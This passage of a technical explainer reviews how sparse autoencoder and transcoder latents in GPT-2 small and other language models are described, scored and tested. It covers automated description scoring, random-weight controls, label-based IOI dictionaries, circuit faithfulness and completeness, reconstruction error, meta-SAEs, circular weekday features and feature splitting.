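| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A gap of three latents could easily be due to chance. The ratings were also more lenient than those for GPT-2 small, because they were based only on top examples.

Of the interpretable latents, 16 of the SAE's and 6 of the transcoder's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. Such latents are easy to label but reveal little about what the model has computed from the text. Excluding them widens the transcoder's lead to 35 interpretable latents against the SAE's 22.

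### Automated descriptions and scores

Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small contain 294,912 latents, far too many to interpret by hand. Researchers therefore ask one language model to describe a latent from examples that activate it. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents this way costs $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

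*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three tasks that judges can have.

| Test | The judge's task |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's activation, which researchers then correlate with the real values |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that contain active tokens |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the tokens marked in a passage are the active ones |

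Simulation is the most demanding test, but it takes the most compute. Detection takes little compute but can give a vague description a high score. For a latent that responds to semicolons in citations, the description "academic writing" might pick out the right passages without identifying the active tokens. Fuzzing would expose this error because the judge has to decide whether the right tokens are marked.

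Interpretability scores depend as much on the test passages as on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages with scores on random passages alone. The random-only scores were much lower, although the SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

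*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting test. The judge sorts 100 passages, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. The score is the share sorted correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. Precision and recall do:

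precision = the share of passages matching the description that activate the latent

recall = the share of passages activating the latent that match the description

These are the earlier measures under other names. Precision corresponds to sensitivity and recall to specificity, because the prediction now runs from the description to the latent. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

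Suppose that two descriptions of the citation-semicolon latent get these invented results on 50 activating passages and 50 others.

| Description | Activating passages matched | Other passages matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Semicolons" | 50 | 10 | 83% | 100% | 91% |
| "Semicolons in psychology citations" | 20 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 57% |

For the second description, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.57, below the ordinary average of 0.70. A high value on one measure can't make up for a low value on the other.

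The broad description, "semicolons", has an F1 of 91% only because half the test passages activate the latent. In ordinary text, perhaps one passage in 1,000 does. Out of 100,000 passages, the description would match all 100 that activate the latent, but also a fifth of the rest, or 19,980. Its precision would fall to 0.5% and its F1 to 1%. Balanced tests therefore overrate broad descriptions of rare latents. One remedy is to replace some of the random passages with near misses, such as semicolons outside citations.

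### Structured descriptions

Ordinary language adds problems of its own, since two descriptions of the same latent may use different words or include irrelevant details. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace it with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category, such as colours. These parts can follow one another, serve as alternatives or apply only in a certain context. A latent for times such as "5 p.m." becomes

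`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

Boggust and colleagues tested structured descriptions on Bloom's latents for GPT-2 small and on latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 100 latents per layer. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and usually shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two existing methods. In GPT-2 small, latents in later layers needed descriptions with more parts and more abstract ones.

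The structured descriptions were also more consistent. When the describing model saw different samples of text for the same latent, it wrote identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the other methods. This comparison favours a restricted language, because two ordinary sentences can mean the same thing without being identical. Even with this advantage, the structured descriptions differed about two-thirds of the time.

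Boggust and colleagues then gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 GPT-2 small latents and asked them to write, for each latent, three phrases that should activate it and a near miss that should not. For 9 of the 12 latents, structured descriptions helped participants separate activating phrases from near misses at least as well as ordinary descriptions did. For the "p.m." latent, every participant with the structured description included "p.m.", whereas one with the ordinary description thought the latent covered any evening time. The structured description was too terse for a latent that responds to days of the week in full sentences, and many participants wrote only "Monday", which barely activated it. The researchers had chosen latents for which both kinds of description were accurate, so the study does not show how people cope with inaccurate ones.

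A latent can have an accurate description without being monosemantic. The language allows alternatives, so "clothing or the name Ernest" is a valid description that could score well. But the description shows the alternatives, so a reader can judge whether they belong together.

### The random-transformer control

A high score could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Some models were untrained, and others were trained models whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. If the scores measure learned computation, these SAEs should get low scores.

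SAEs for models with random weights often scored almost as well as SAEs for trained models. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a further control, which gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

That last result suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. The label "active on this word" would be correct even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also show in toy models that random networks can preserve, or even increase, sparse structure in their inputs.

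In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter notes that single-token latents are the easiest to score, and that all three random-model latents sampled in the appendix of the paper under discussion were of this kind. As a counterexample, the commenter cites a latent from a trained model that tracks position in the text, and argues that an SAE would not find it in a random model. The commenter also quotes a 2023 control in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random one-layer model. That SAE also produced many single-token latents, but Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of the others. A more sceptical commenter was not surprised by the new result, and suspects that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

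Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the single-token explanation. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not increase. However, entropy does not measure quality, because the control with changing embeddings had the highest values.

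They claim only that average scores cannot establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. The gap between trained and random versions was also wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. GPT-2 small is near the small end of the range, so its scores may be more informative, but only running the same control on it could settle this. The control would be most useful for the early layers, where many latents respond to single tokens and the human ratings were among the highest.

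Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. On Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on their sorting test. A version whose writing directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 to 0.88. They conclude that a high score alone does not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 with something learned in training. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. More importantly, the sorting test uses only when a latent is active, which depends on the direction it reads, and training could change that direction freely. When the reading directions were fixed at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored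 above 0.7. The test is therefore sensitive to what a latent reads, but it doesn't measure whether the label fits what the latent writes.

### What a label should predict about the output

Latents with similar inputs can have opposite effects. In the later layers of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found latents that respond to a name from earlier in the text and raise its score. These come mainly from heads 9.6 and 9.9. In layer 10, they found latents that respond to an earlier token and lower its score, including one that comes mainly from head 10.7. The label "this token appeared earlier" could describe the inputs of both kinds. A layer 9 latent that is active on "16" in numbered lists raises the score of "17", an effect that the label "numbered lists" would leave out.

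A complete label should therefore let a reader predict which scores the latent changes, in which direction, and where removing it would matter. The "board" latent meets this standard fairly well. Its output direction favours "board" more than any other token in the vocabulary. When Kissane and colleagues removed the latent wherever it was active in 10 million tokens, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

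That latent is in the last layer of its model, so it can have little effect through later components. The "and" latents in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, by contrast, help determine where the name movers attend. A list of the tokens they directly promote would reveal little about this role, so their label should instead predict a change in attention.

Boggust and colleagues include an automated check of a latent's effects. They let the model continue random text, once with the latent turned up and once with it ablated, and ask a judge which continuations match the latent's description. A latent can fail this check even if the description of the inputs that activate it is correct. In the two-layer model, for example, one latent is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and mainly raises the score of question marks. A judge looking for "Which" questions might miss that effect, but a label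 that includes both the context and the question mark would predict it.

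## Testing whether the latents carry the computation

A latent can have an accurate label even if GPT-2 small never uses the information it represents. Kissane and colleagues used ablations to find latents that matter for IOI, but such results are hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary for the task could achieve. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference IOI dictionary from labels and ran the same tests on it and several SAEs. An earlier version under the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) includes some figures that the later one omits and is more pessimistic about SAEs.

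### A reference dictionary built from labels

The IOI circuit depends on three attributes of a prompt: the right name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues find the direction for "the right name is Mary" in an activation, such as a head's output, by averaging the activation over all prompts where Mary is the right name and subtracting its average over all prompts. The table shows this calculation for a made-up activation of two numbers.

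| Prompts | Average activation | Minus the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| All | (4, 4) | |
| Right name is Mary | (6, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Repeated name is John | (4, 3) | (0, −1) |
| Right name comes first | (5, 6) | (1, 2) |

The reconstruction is the overall average plus the three vectors that apply to the prompt. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", this gives

(4, 4) + (2, 0) + (0, −1) + (1, 2) = (7, 5).

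If the real activation is (7.2, 4.9), the reconstruction error is (0.2, −0.1).

The subtraction isolates one attribute because the attributes vary independently. Prompts with Mary as the correct name have the same mix of repeated names and orders as the whole set, so the effects of those attributes cancel out. If an activation doesn't represent an attribute linearly, the average activation is the same for every value of that attribute, so the attribute's vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows, even though the attribute was labelled.

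Three vectors are enough for each prompt because every prompt has exactly one right name, one repeated name and one order. With 216 names, the whole dictionary can have up to 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 vectors. Each vector is either absent or present at a fixed strength, unlike an SAE latent, whose strength can vary. This suits names, but it would not suit a property that comes in degrees, such as sentiment.

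Adding the vectors also assumes that the model represents "Mary" the same way whether the name comes first or second. Makelov and colleagues checked this with a more detailed dictionary that has a separate vector for each combination of name and order. The simpler dictionary explained, on average, at least 91% of the variance in the more detailed dictionary's reconstructions for every class of head and type of activation.

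The label-based dictionary also added a detail to the circuit. When Makelov and colleagues split the attention scores of name mover 10.0 into pairs of vectors, most pairs contributed almost nothing. One pair that did matter unexpectedly lowers the head's attention to the right name. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written this name to the last position, and head 10.0 reads it there. Since the head also lowers its attention to the repeated name, it effectively relies on the order of the names to tell them apart.

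### Running the model on the reconstruction and on the error

A dictionary is sufficient for a task if the model can still do the task when its reconstructions replace the real activations. Makelov and colleagues measure this by

sufficiency = logit difference with reconstructions / original logit difference,

where both differences are averages over many prompts. The original is about 3.3 on their prompts. They replace the activations of a whole group of heads at once, such as the name movers together with their backups, which gives a stronger effect than replacing a single head's.

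A dictionary can pass this test even if its reconstruction error also contains enough information to do the task. The necessity test therefore removes the reconstruction and keeps the overall average plus the error. In the example, the activation (7.2, 4.9) becomes (4, 4) + (0.2, −0.1) = (4.2, 3.9). If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with the average alone:

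necessity = 1 − |D_error − D_average| / |D_original − D_average|,

where each D is a logit difference. Suppose the original difference of 3.3 falls to 0.3 with the average alone but only to 0.9 with the error added. Necessity is then 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 80%, because the error preserves a fifth of what the average removes.

The label-based dictionary did well on both tests. Ordinary SAEs, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, also did well when Makelov and colleagues trained them on IOI prompts, but not when they were trained on general web text. The researchers suggest that IOI prompts are better training data for this task.

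The poor result may not apply to the SAEs of Kissane and colleagues, which reconstruct all of a layer's heads together and preserved the logit difference well in layers 1 to 6. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each activation of each head, with 8,192 latents, and between 20% and 90% of them were dead. They did not tune training exhaustively and expect that better SAEs are possible.

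### Changing one attribute by swapping latents

Reconstructions can be sufficient and necessary even if every latent mixes several attributes. To test whether a dictionary separates them, Makelov and colleagues try to edit one attribute and leave the others alone. Suppose the average activation for prompts with Ann as the right name is (1, 4), so that her vector is (−3, 0). To change Mary to Ann, they subtract Mary's vector and add Ann's:

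(7.2, 4.9) − (2, 0) + (−3, 0) = (2.2, 4.9).

They then run the rest of the model. For comparison, they patch in the real activation from a prompt that has Ann in place of Mary. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token in both runs.

SAE latents have no built-in labels, and several may represent Mary together. For each pair of prompts, a search algorithm therefore chooses up to k latents to change, to bring the activation as close as possible to the altered prompt's. It can remove latents that are active on the original prompt and add latents that are active on the altered one. With k = 2, it can make one removal and one addition, as in the label-based edit.

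An SAE could exploit this test by having one latent for every combination of right name, repeated name and order. About 93,000 latents would be enough. Swapping one of these latents for another could make any edit, but it would replace the whole representation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If v is one latent's contribution and r is the reconstruction minus its constant part, the latent's weight is

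weight = (v · r) / (r · r).

In the example, r = (7, 5) − (4, 4) = (3, 1). The weights are 0.6 for Mary, −0.1 for John and 0.5 for the order, which add up to 1. Changing Mary to Ann therefore removes 60% of the reconstruction, while swapping a single latent that represents the whole combination would remove all of it.

| Dictionary | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label-based | IOI prompts | Over 80% of edits match the real altered activation |
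| Ordinary SAE | IOI prompts | Clearly worse than labels, even with up to 6 changes |
| Gated or TopK SAE | IOI prompts | Close to labels with 2 changes |
| Ordinary SAE | Web text | Often needs 32 or more changes |
| SAE with random writing directions | IOI prompts | About as poor as the SAE trained on web text |

The 80% figure comes from the 2024 version and doesn't mean much for edits to the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues noted that for this attribute, leaving the activation unedited often gives the same prediction as patching in the altered one, so an edit that does nothing would appear to succeed.

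The two versions' conclusions differ most on SAEs trained on IOI prompts. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues concluded that these SAEs fell short of the label-based dictionary. In the later version, they added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which calculate whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. Both were competitive with the label-based dictionary, especially TopK. But they helped the TopK SAEs by allowing three active latents per activation to match the three attributes, and nobody knows the right number in advance for ordinary text.

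SAEs trained on web text did much worse, and they are more relevant to someone who wants to discover features without first choosing a task. In some parts of the circuit, even 32 changes failed. The edits that succeeded often removed nearly all of the original reconstruction, so they were closer to replacing the activation than editing it.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a baseline SAE on IOI prompts, keeping its writing directions at their random starting values. It gave about as much control as the SAEs trained on web text, so directions learned from web text had no visible advantage over random ones with better-matched training data. This does not quite rule out that the web-text SAEs learned something useful, because the baseline could still learn when to activate each random direction.

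The IOI experiments don't show whether TopK SAEs trained on general text would do better, but a test on a different model suggests that the problem would remain. Makelov and colleagues used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and a prompt about a child who loves both an animal and a sport. When they used a label-based edit to change the animal, the new animal scored highest of the six possible animals 73% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they patched in the real altered activation. Edits using TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training text were less successful than the label-based edits, even with eight changes.

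They also tested the greater-than task, again with SAEs trained on the task's own prompts. In 90% of cases, swapping two latents in the outputs of seven attention heads gave the same prediction as using real altered activations, compared with 38% without an edit. This version of the task is narrow, with start years from 1701 to 1720. The edits change only the information the heads pass on about the start year, not how the MLPs compare years.

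Makelov and colleagues also tried picking the latents with the highest F1 score for the attribute they wanted to change, instead of letting the algorithm choose freely. For SAEs trained on IOI prompts, this worked almost as well, so the latents whose activity best matches an attribute are mostly the ones that control it. SAEs trained on web text again needed many changes.

### Whether the labels favour human concepts

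The comparison could be unfair to a dictionary that divides the same information differently. Makelov and colleagues describe several alternatives. For example, a model could represent a name as a gender plus a small correction for the individual name, or it could use latents for overlapping groups of names, so that only the combination of active latents identifies Mary.

They think their own SAEs are closest to this second scheme. One latent for name mover 9.9 responded to 23 names, including Elijah, Emily and Elizabeth. On web text, a latent of this kind was active before words beginning with "E" and raised their scores. Someone who looked only for a "Mary" or "Emily" latent would miss this structure.

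Makelov and colleagues reply that human concepts are useful targets because they are what people want to understand and control. They also designed the tests to allow for other representations. The sufficiency and necessity tests do not use the labels, and the editing algorithm can combine any latents, including those without a description. In the later version, they add that the labels come from the circuit itself and have to pass the tests too, which some natural sets of labels fail to do. For instance, labelling the first, second and third name in the sentence gave poor reconstructions.

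This is a good defence against the objection that the labels are arbitrary, but the editing test measures only control over the chosen attributes, so a dictionary gets no credit for separating some other variable. The tests also can't distinguish between labels that always coincide. All the templates join the names with "and", so the order vector would pass whether the model tracks which name comes first or, as Kissane and colleagues' tests suggest, which side of "and" each name is on.

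### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The tests so far apply to a dictionary at one stage of a circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for testing a whole circuit in their original IOI study. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference with everything outside X ablated.

- A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that F(C) ≈ F(M).
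- It is complete if the two still agree after researchers remove any set K of the circuit's units from both, so that F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K).
- It is minimal if every unit matters in some situation. For each unit v, there must be a set K of other units in the circuit such that removing v along with K changes the score substantially more than removing K alone.

Completeness and minimality account for backups. Suppose a model can do a task with either latent A or latent B, and latent D does nothing.

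| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, because without A the circuit fails but the model still has B | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes, because each matters once the other is gone |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No, because D never matters |

All three circuits pass a test of faithfulness alone, including the one that leaves out the backup. But checking completeness fully is impractical because a circuit of 20 latents has about a million subsets, and one of 200 has about 10⁶⁰. Researchers can search for subsets that reveal a problem, as Wang and colleagues did, but failing to find one does not prove that the circuit is complete.

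Ablating latents one at a time is much quicker, but it would find no effect for either A or B. This is a practical problem for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, ablating most latents individually has no effect. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma and 255 in Llama. Ranking latents by this effect leaves the rest in random order, and as circuits grew, this method performed worse than methods that use gradients. The paper attributes the zero effects to redundancy. If that is right, a latent with no effect of its own may still belong in a complete circuit.

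### What reconstruction error hides

A circuit of latents can also get a perfect score while missing much of the computation. Suppose that the original logit difference of 3.3 consists of 2.0 from the latents and 1.3 from the reconstruction error, and that the two simply add up. Researchers who keep the error in place get 3.3 with all the latents and 1.3 with none. The faithfulness formula that Arora and colleagues use, which measures a circuit against the score with all units ablated, then gives

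(3.3 − 1.3) / (3.3 − 1.3) = 100%.

The score is 100%, even though the error supplies 39% of the original difference, because every term in the score includes the error. If the researchers remove the error, the latents recover only 2.0 of the 3.3, or 61%. Both scores are useful because the first shows that the circuit has all the relevant latents, and the second shows how much of the behaviour the latents explain. Reporting the score of the error alone would also reveal its contribution.

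Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, kept the error when they tested circuits of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. On their prompts, the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. A large unexplained share does not necessarily mean the error matters for the task. For example, removing the error in layer 5 of GPT-2 small had little effect on IOI. But without a test like that, a circuit's score could depend heavily on parts of the activations that nobody has interpreted.

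Keeping the error can also make latents look less important than they are. Li and Subramani calculate the error on the intact prompt and hold it fixed during ablations. If they ablate a latent in an early layer, the errors in later layers still contain information from the run in which that latent was active, which can restore some of what the ablation removed.

### How a CLT can be accurate but unfaithful

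A CLT might skip steps of the greater-than circuit and still predict the right years, and its training objective can favour such shortcuts. Suppose one MLP detects a property and a later MLP uses the result to compute a second property. If the second property always accompanies the first in the training text, a CLT can rebuild both MLPs' outputs with a separate latent for each step, or with a single latent that reads the earlier MLP's input and writes to both outputs.

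The single latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each latent by λ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a), where a is the latent's activation and ‖W‖ is the joint length of its writing directions. If c, the activations and the length of each writing direction are all 1, the two separate latents incur a total penalty of 2λ tanh(1) ≈ 1.52λ. The single latent's two directions have a joint length of √2, so its penalty is λ tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89λ. Both solutions reconstruct the MLPs perfectly, so training favours the single latent, which leaves out the second step.

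Researchers could distinguish between the two solutions by intervening on the model, but not by measuring reconstruction on ordinary text. If they remove the first property from the residual stream after the earlier MLP has written it, the real later MLP no longer computes the second property. The single CLT latent is already active by then, so it still predicts the second property.

This calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it affects real CLTs. A good test would be to patch MLP 8's output in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit and see whether the outputs of MLPs 9 to 11 change as Goodfire's CLT predicts.

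### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that passes the ablation tests may still tell us little about a task if its units change from prompt to prompt, or if every other task needs the same units. Li and Subramani therefore propose two more criteria, consistency across prompts and specificity to a task. They tested these criteria on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, but not in GPT-2 small.

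For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the units that made this cut on at least half of the prompts. They then measured:

reuse = the average share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is ablated

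They tested SAE latents only in Gemma 2 2B. The gaps in the table are percentages of the model's original accuracy.

| Units | Number in the model | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 234 | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are therefore stable but not specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The other four models showed the same pattern. Latents behave much like neurons, and most of their advantage in reuse comes from a single task, addition. However, their circuits are smaller, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons, for similar effects on accuracy.

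Some of the latents' specificity may come from sparsity. Setting a latent to zero has no effect on a task where it is already inactive, whatever it represents. A large gap between two tasks therefore shows that they activate different latents, possibly because their prompts contain different words.

The IOI result is the most relevant to GPT-2 small. The task's circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 256 latents, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own top 10% of latents, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the prompt's template, while the latents that select the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, but the top 10% is 1,000 to 3,000 latents per prompt, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

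Low reuse is also not necessarily a fault in the circuit. The label-based IOI dictionary would score badly on this measure, even though it describes every prompt the same way. Each prompt uses one vector for the order of the names and two for the names. An order vector applies to about half the prompts, but with 216 names, a particular name vector applies to fewer than one in 200. Reuse could therefore be at most a third. For tasks like IOI, it would be fairer to check for recurring roles, such as "the latent for the right name", than for recurring latents.

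High reuse between tasks is also ambiguous. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Li and Subramani suggest that these may do general work that every task needs. Researchers have sometimes inferred from shared components that two tasks use the same algorithm, as with IOI and copying from a list in GPT-2 Medium, but overlap alone is weak evidence for this because circuits of heads and MLPs also overlap for tasks as different as addition and science questions.

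In Li and Subramani's experiments, which heads and MLPs ended up in a circuit depended more on the attribution method than on the task. They used both integrated gradients and RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues applied to neurons, and measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, had an average overlap of 0.56.

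## Judging whether the latents are independent of one another

A circuit diagram shows each latent as a separate node, which suggests that the latents are independent. Independence can mean at least five things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The latent is not composed of others | Try to rebuild its writing direction from a few simpler directions |
| It does not duplicate others | Add it to a dictionary and see whether the reconstruction improves |
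| It is not statistically tied to others | Compare how often two latents are active together with how often they would coincide by chance |
| Researchers can change it alone | Change its activation and check that other properties stay the same |
| It returns when researchers retrain the dictionary | Train again from different random weights and look for a match |

A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are never active on the same token, so they are statistically dependent, but neither is made of the other. A latent for blue squares might appear in every training run and still be a combination of "blue" and "square".

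### Latents made of other latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs for the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

The first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has a length of 5 along some direction. If the smaller SAE has no latent for that direction, adding one that contributes 4.9 reduces the squared error from 25 to 0.01. If the smaller SAE already contributes 4.9, the total becomes 9.8 and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 23.04. The added latent therefore carries new information if the error falls, and overlaps with existing latents if it rises.

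Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues counted a latent as new if its writing direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE (the similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). By this rule, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE were missing from the 768-latent one, and adding them reduced the squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. The errors of small dictionaries therefore come partly from whole features that they lack.

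The overlapping latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some replacements were narrower versions of one latent, but others resembled several latents at once, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them. Smith's example of coloured shapes predicts this, because in it a dictionary with spare capacity learns nine combinations instead of six basic properties.

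To break such combinations into their parts, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's writing directions. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 directions of one large SAE. On average, four meta-latents were active per direction.

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
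| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R" |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

In a test, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong answers described random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough.

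The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2 small's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice test because it does not depend on descriptions.

Still, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions. Suppose the direction for Einstein is

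0.6 × (scientist) + 0.48 × (German) + 0.64 × (remainder),

where the three parts are perpendicular and have length one. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the two named parts account for 59% of the direction. The remainder could be what distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, another German physicist. A latent can therefore be largely composite and still contain something of its own.

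The decomposition also describes the dictionary's geometry, but the model may not use the parts separately. Researchers could test this by removing only the "German" part of the Einstein latent's contribution and checking whether predictions about his nationality change while predictions about his work do not.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic units, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the latents in their smallest dictionaries had matches in every larger one. The two results are compatible because a broad latent can remain in a larger dictionary alongside combinations that include it.

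### Features that need several directions

A latent may also be a fragment of a larger feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call it reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

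- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b);
- a and b are never active together.

Latitude and longitude illustrate the first condition and dog breeds the second. If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

If Monday is at (1, 0) on the circle of weekdays described earlier, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). When the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and when the horizontal coordinate is 0.62, the vertical one must be 0.78 or −0.78. The coordinates are therefore not independent, and rotating the circle does not change this. Both coordinates are also nonzero for most days.

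Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points that lie close to zero along any one direction. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

An SAE tends to divide a circular feature, such as the one for days of the week, among many latents. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to be active for most days, so the sparsity penalty favours more latents, each pointing towards a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped Bloom's latents for GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters with similar writing directions. They rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and examined the main directions in which the results varied.

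In layer 7, researchers found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. The radius varies with activation intensity, so each shape is more like a cone. On a combination of the two scores, the cluster for days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. The researchers had already found the circles by eye, and the months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The scores therefore help with searching but are not a definitive test.

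It is unclear whether GPT-2 small uses these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems correctly, about as many as guessing would get. Engels and colleagues ran their causal tests on two larger models that did much better, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer. The circle is therefore part of the computation in those models, but the evidence for GPT-2 small shows only that its activations contain the circle, as with the number line of start years in the greater-than circuit.

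If a model computes with weekdays arranged on a circle, a diagram of separate weekday latents makes the computation look more complicated than it is. The diagram needs seven links to show moving two days ahead (Monday to Wednesday, Tuesday to Thursday and so on), but a single rotation by two-sevenths of a turn handles all seven days. Each latent may have a good label, but the order of the days is represented only in the relations between latents.

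Engels and colleagues are unsure why they did not find more features like these. There may be few of them, or many may have more than two dimensions. Their definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical, so a feature that meets it is not necessarily a unit that the model uses.

### Splitting, absorption and occlusion

Duplication is less obvious when latents share a property than when they are near-copies. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which a latent for base64 text (an encoding that looks like random letters and digits) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. These three latents are not exact duplicates, but someone who wants to remove everything the model represents about base64 has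 to find them all.

After absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it would otherwise cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with one latent for words that start with "L" and another for "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion" because the specific latent replaces it there.

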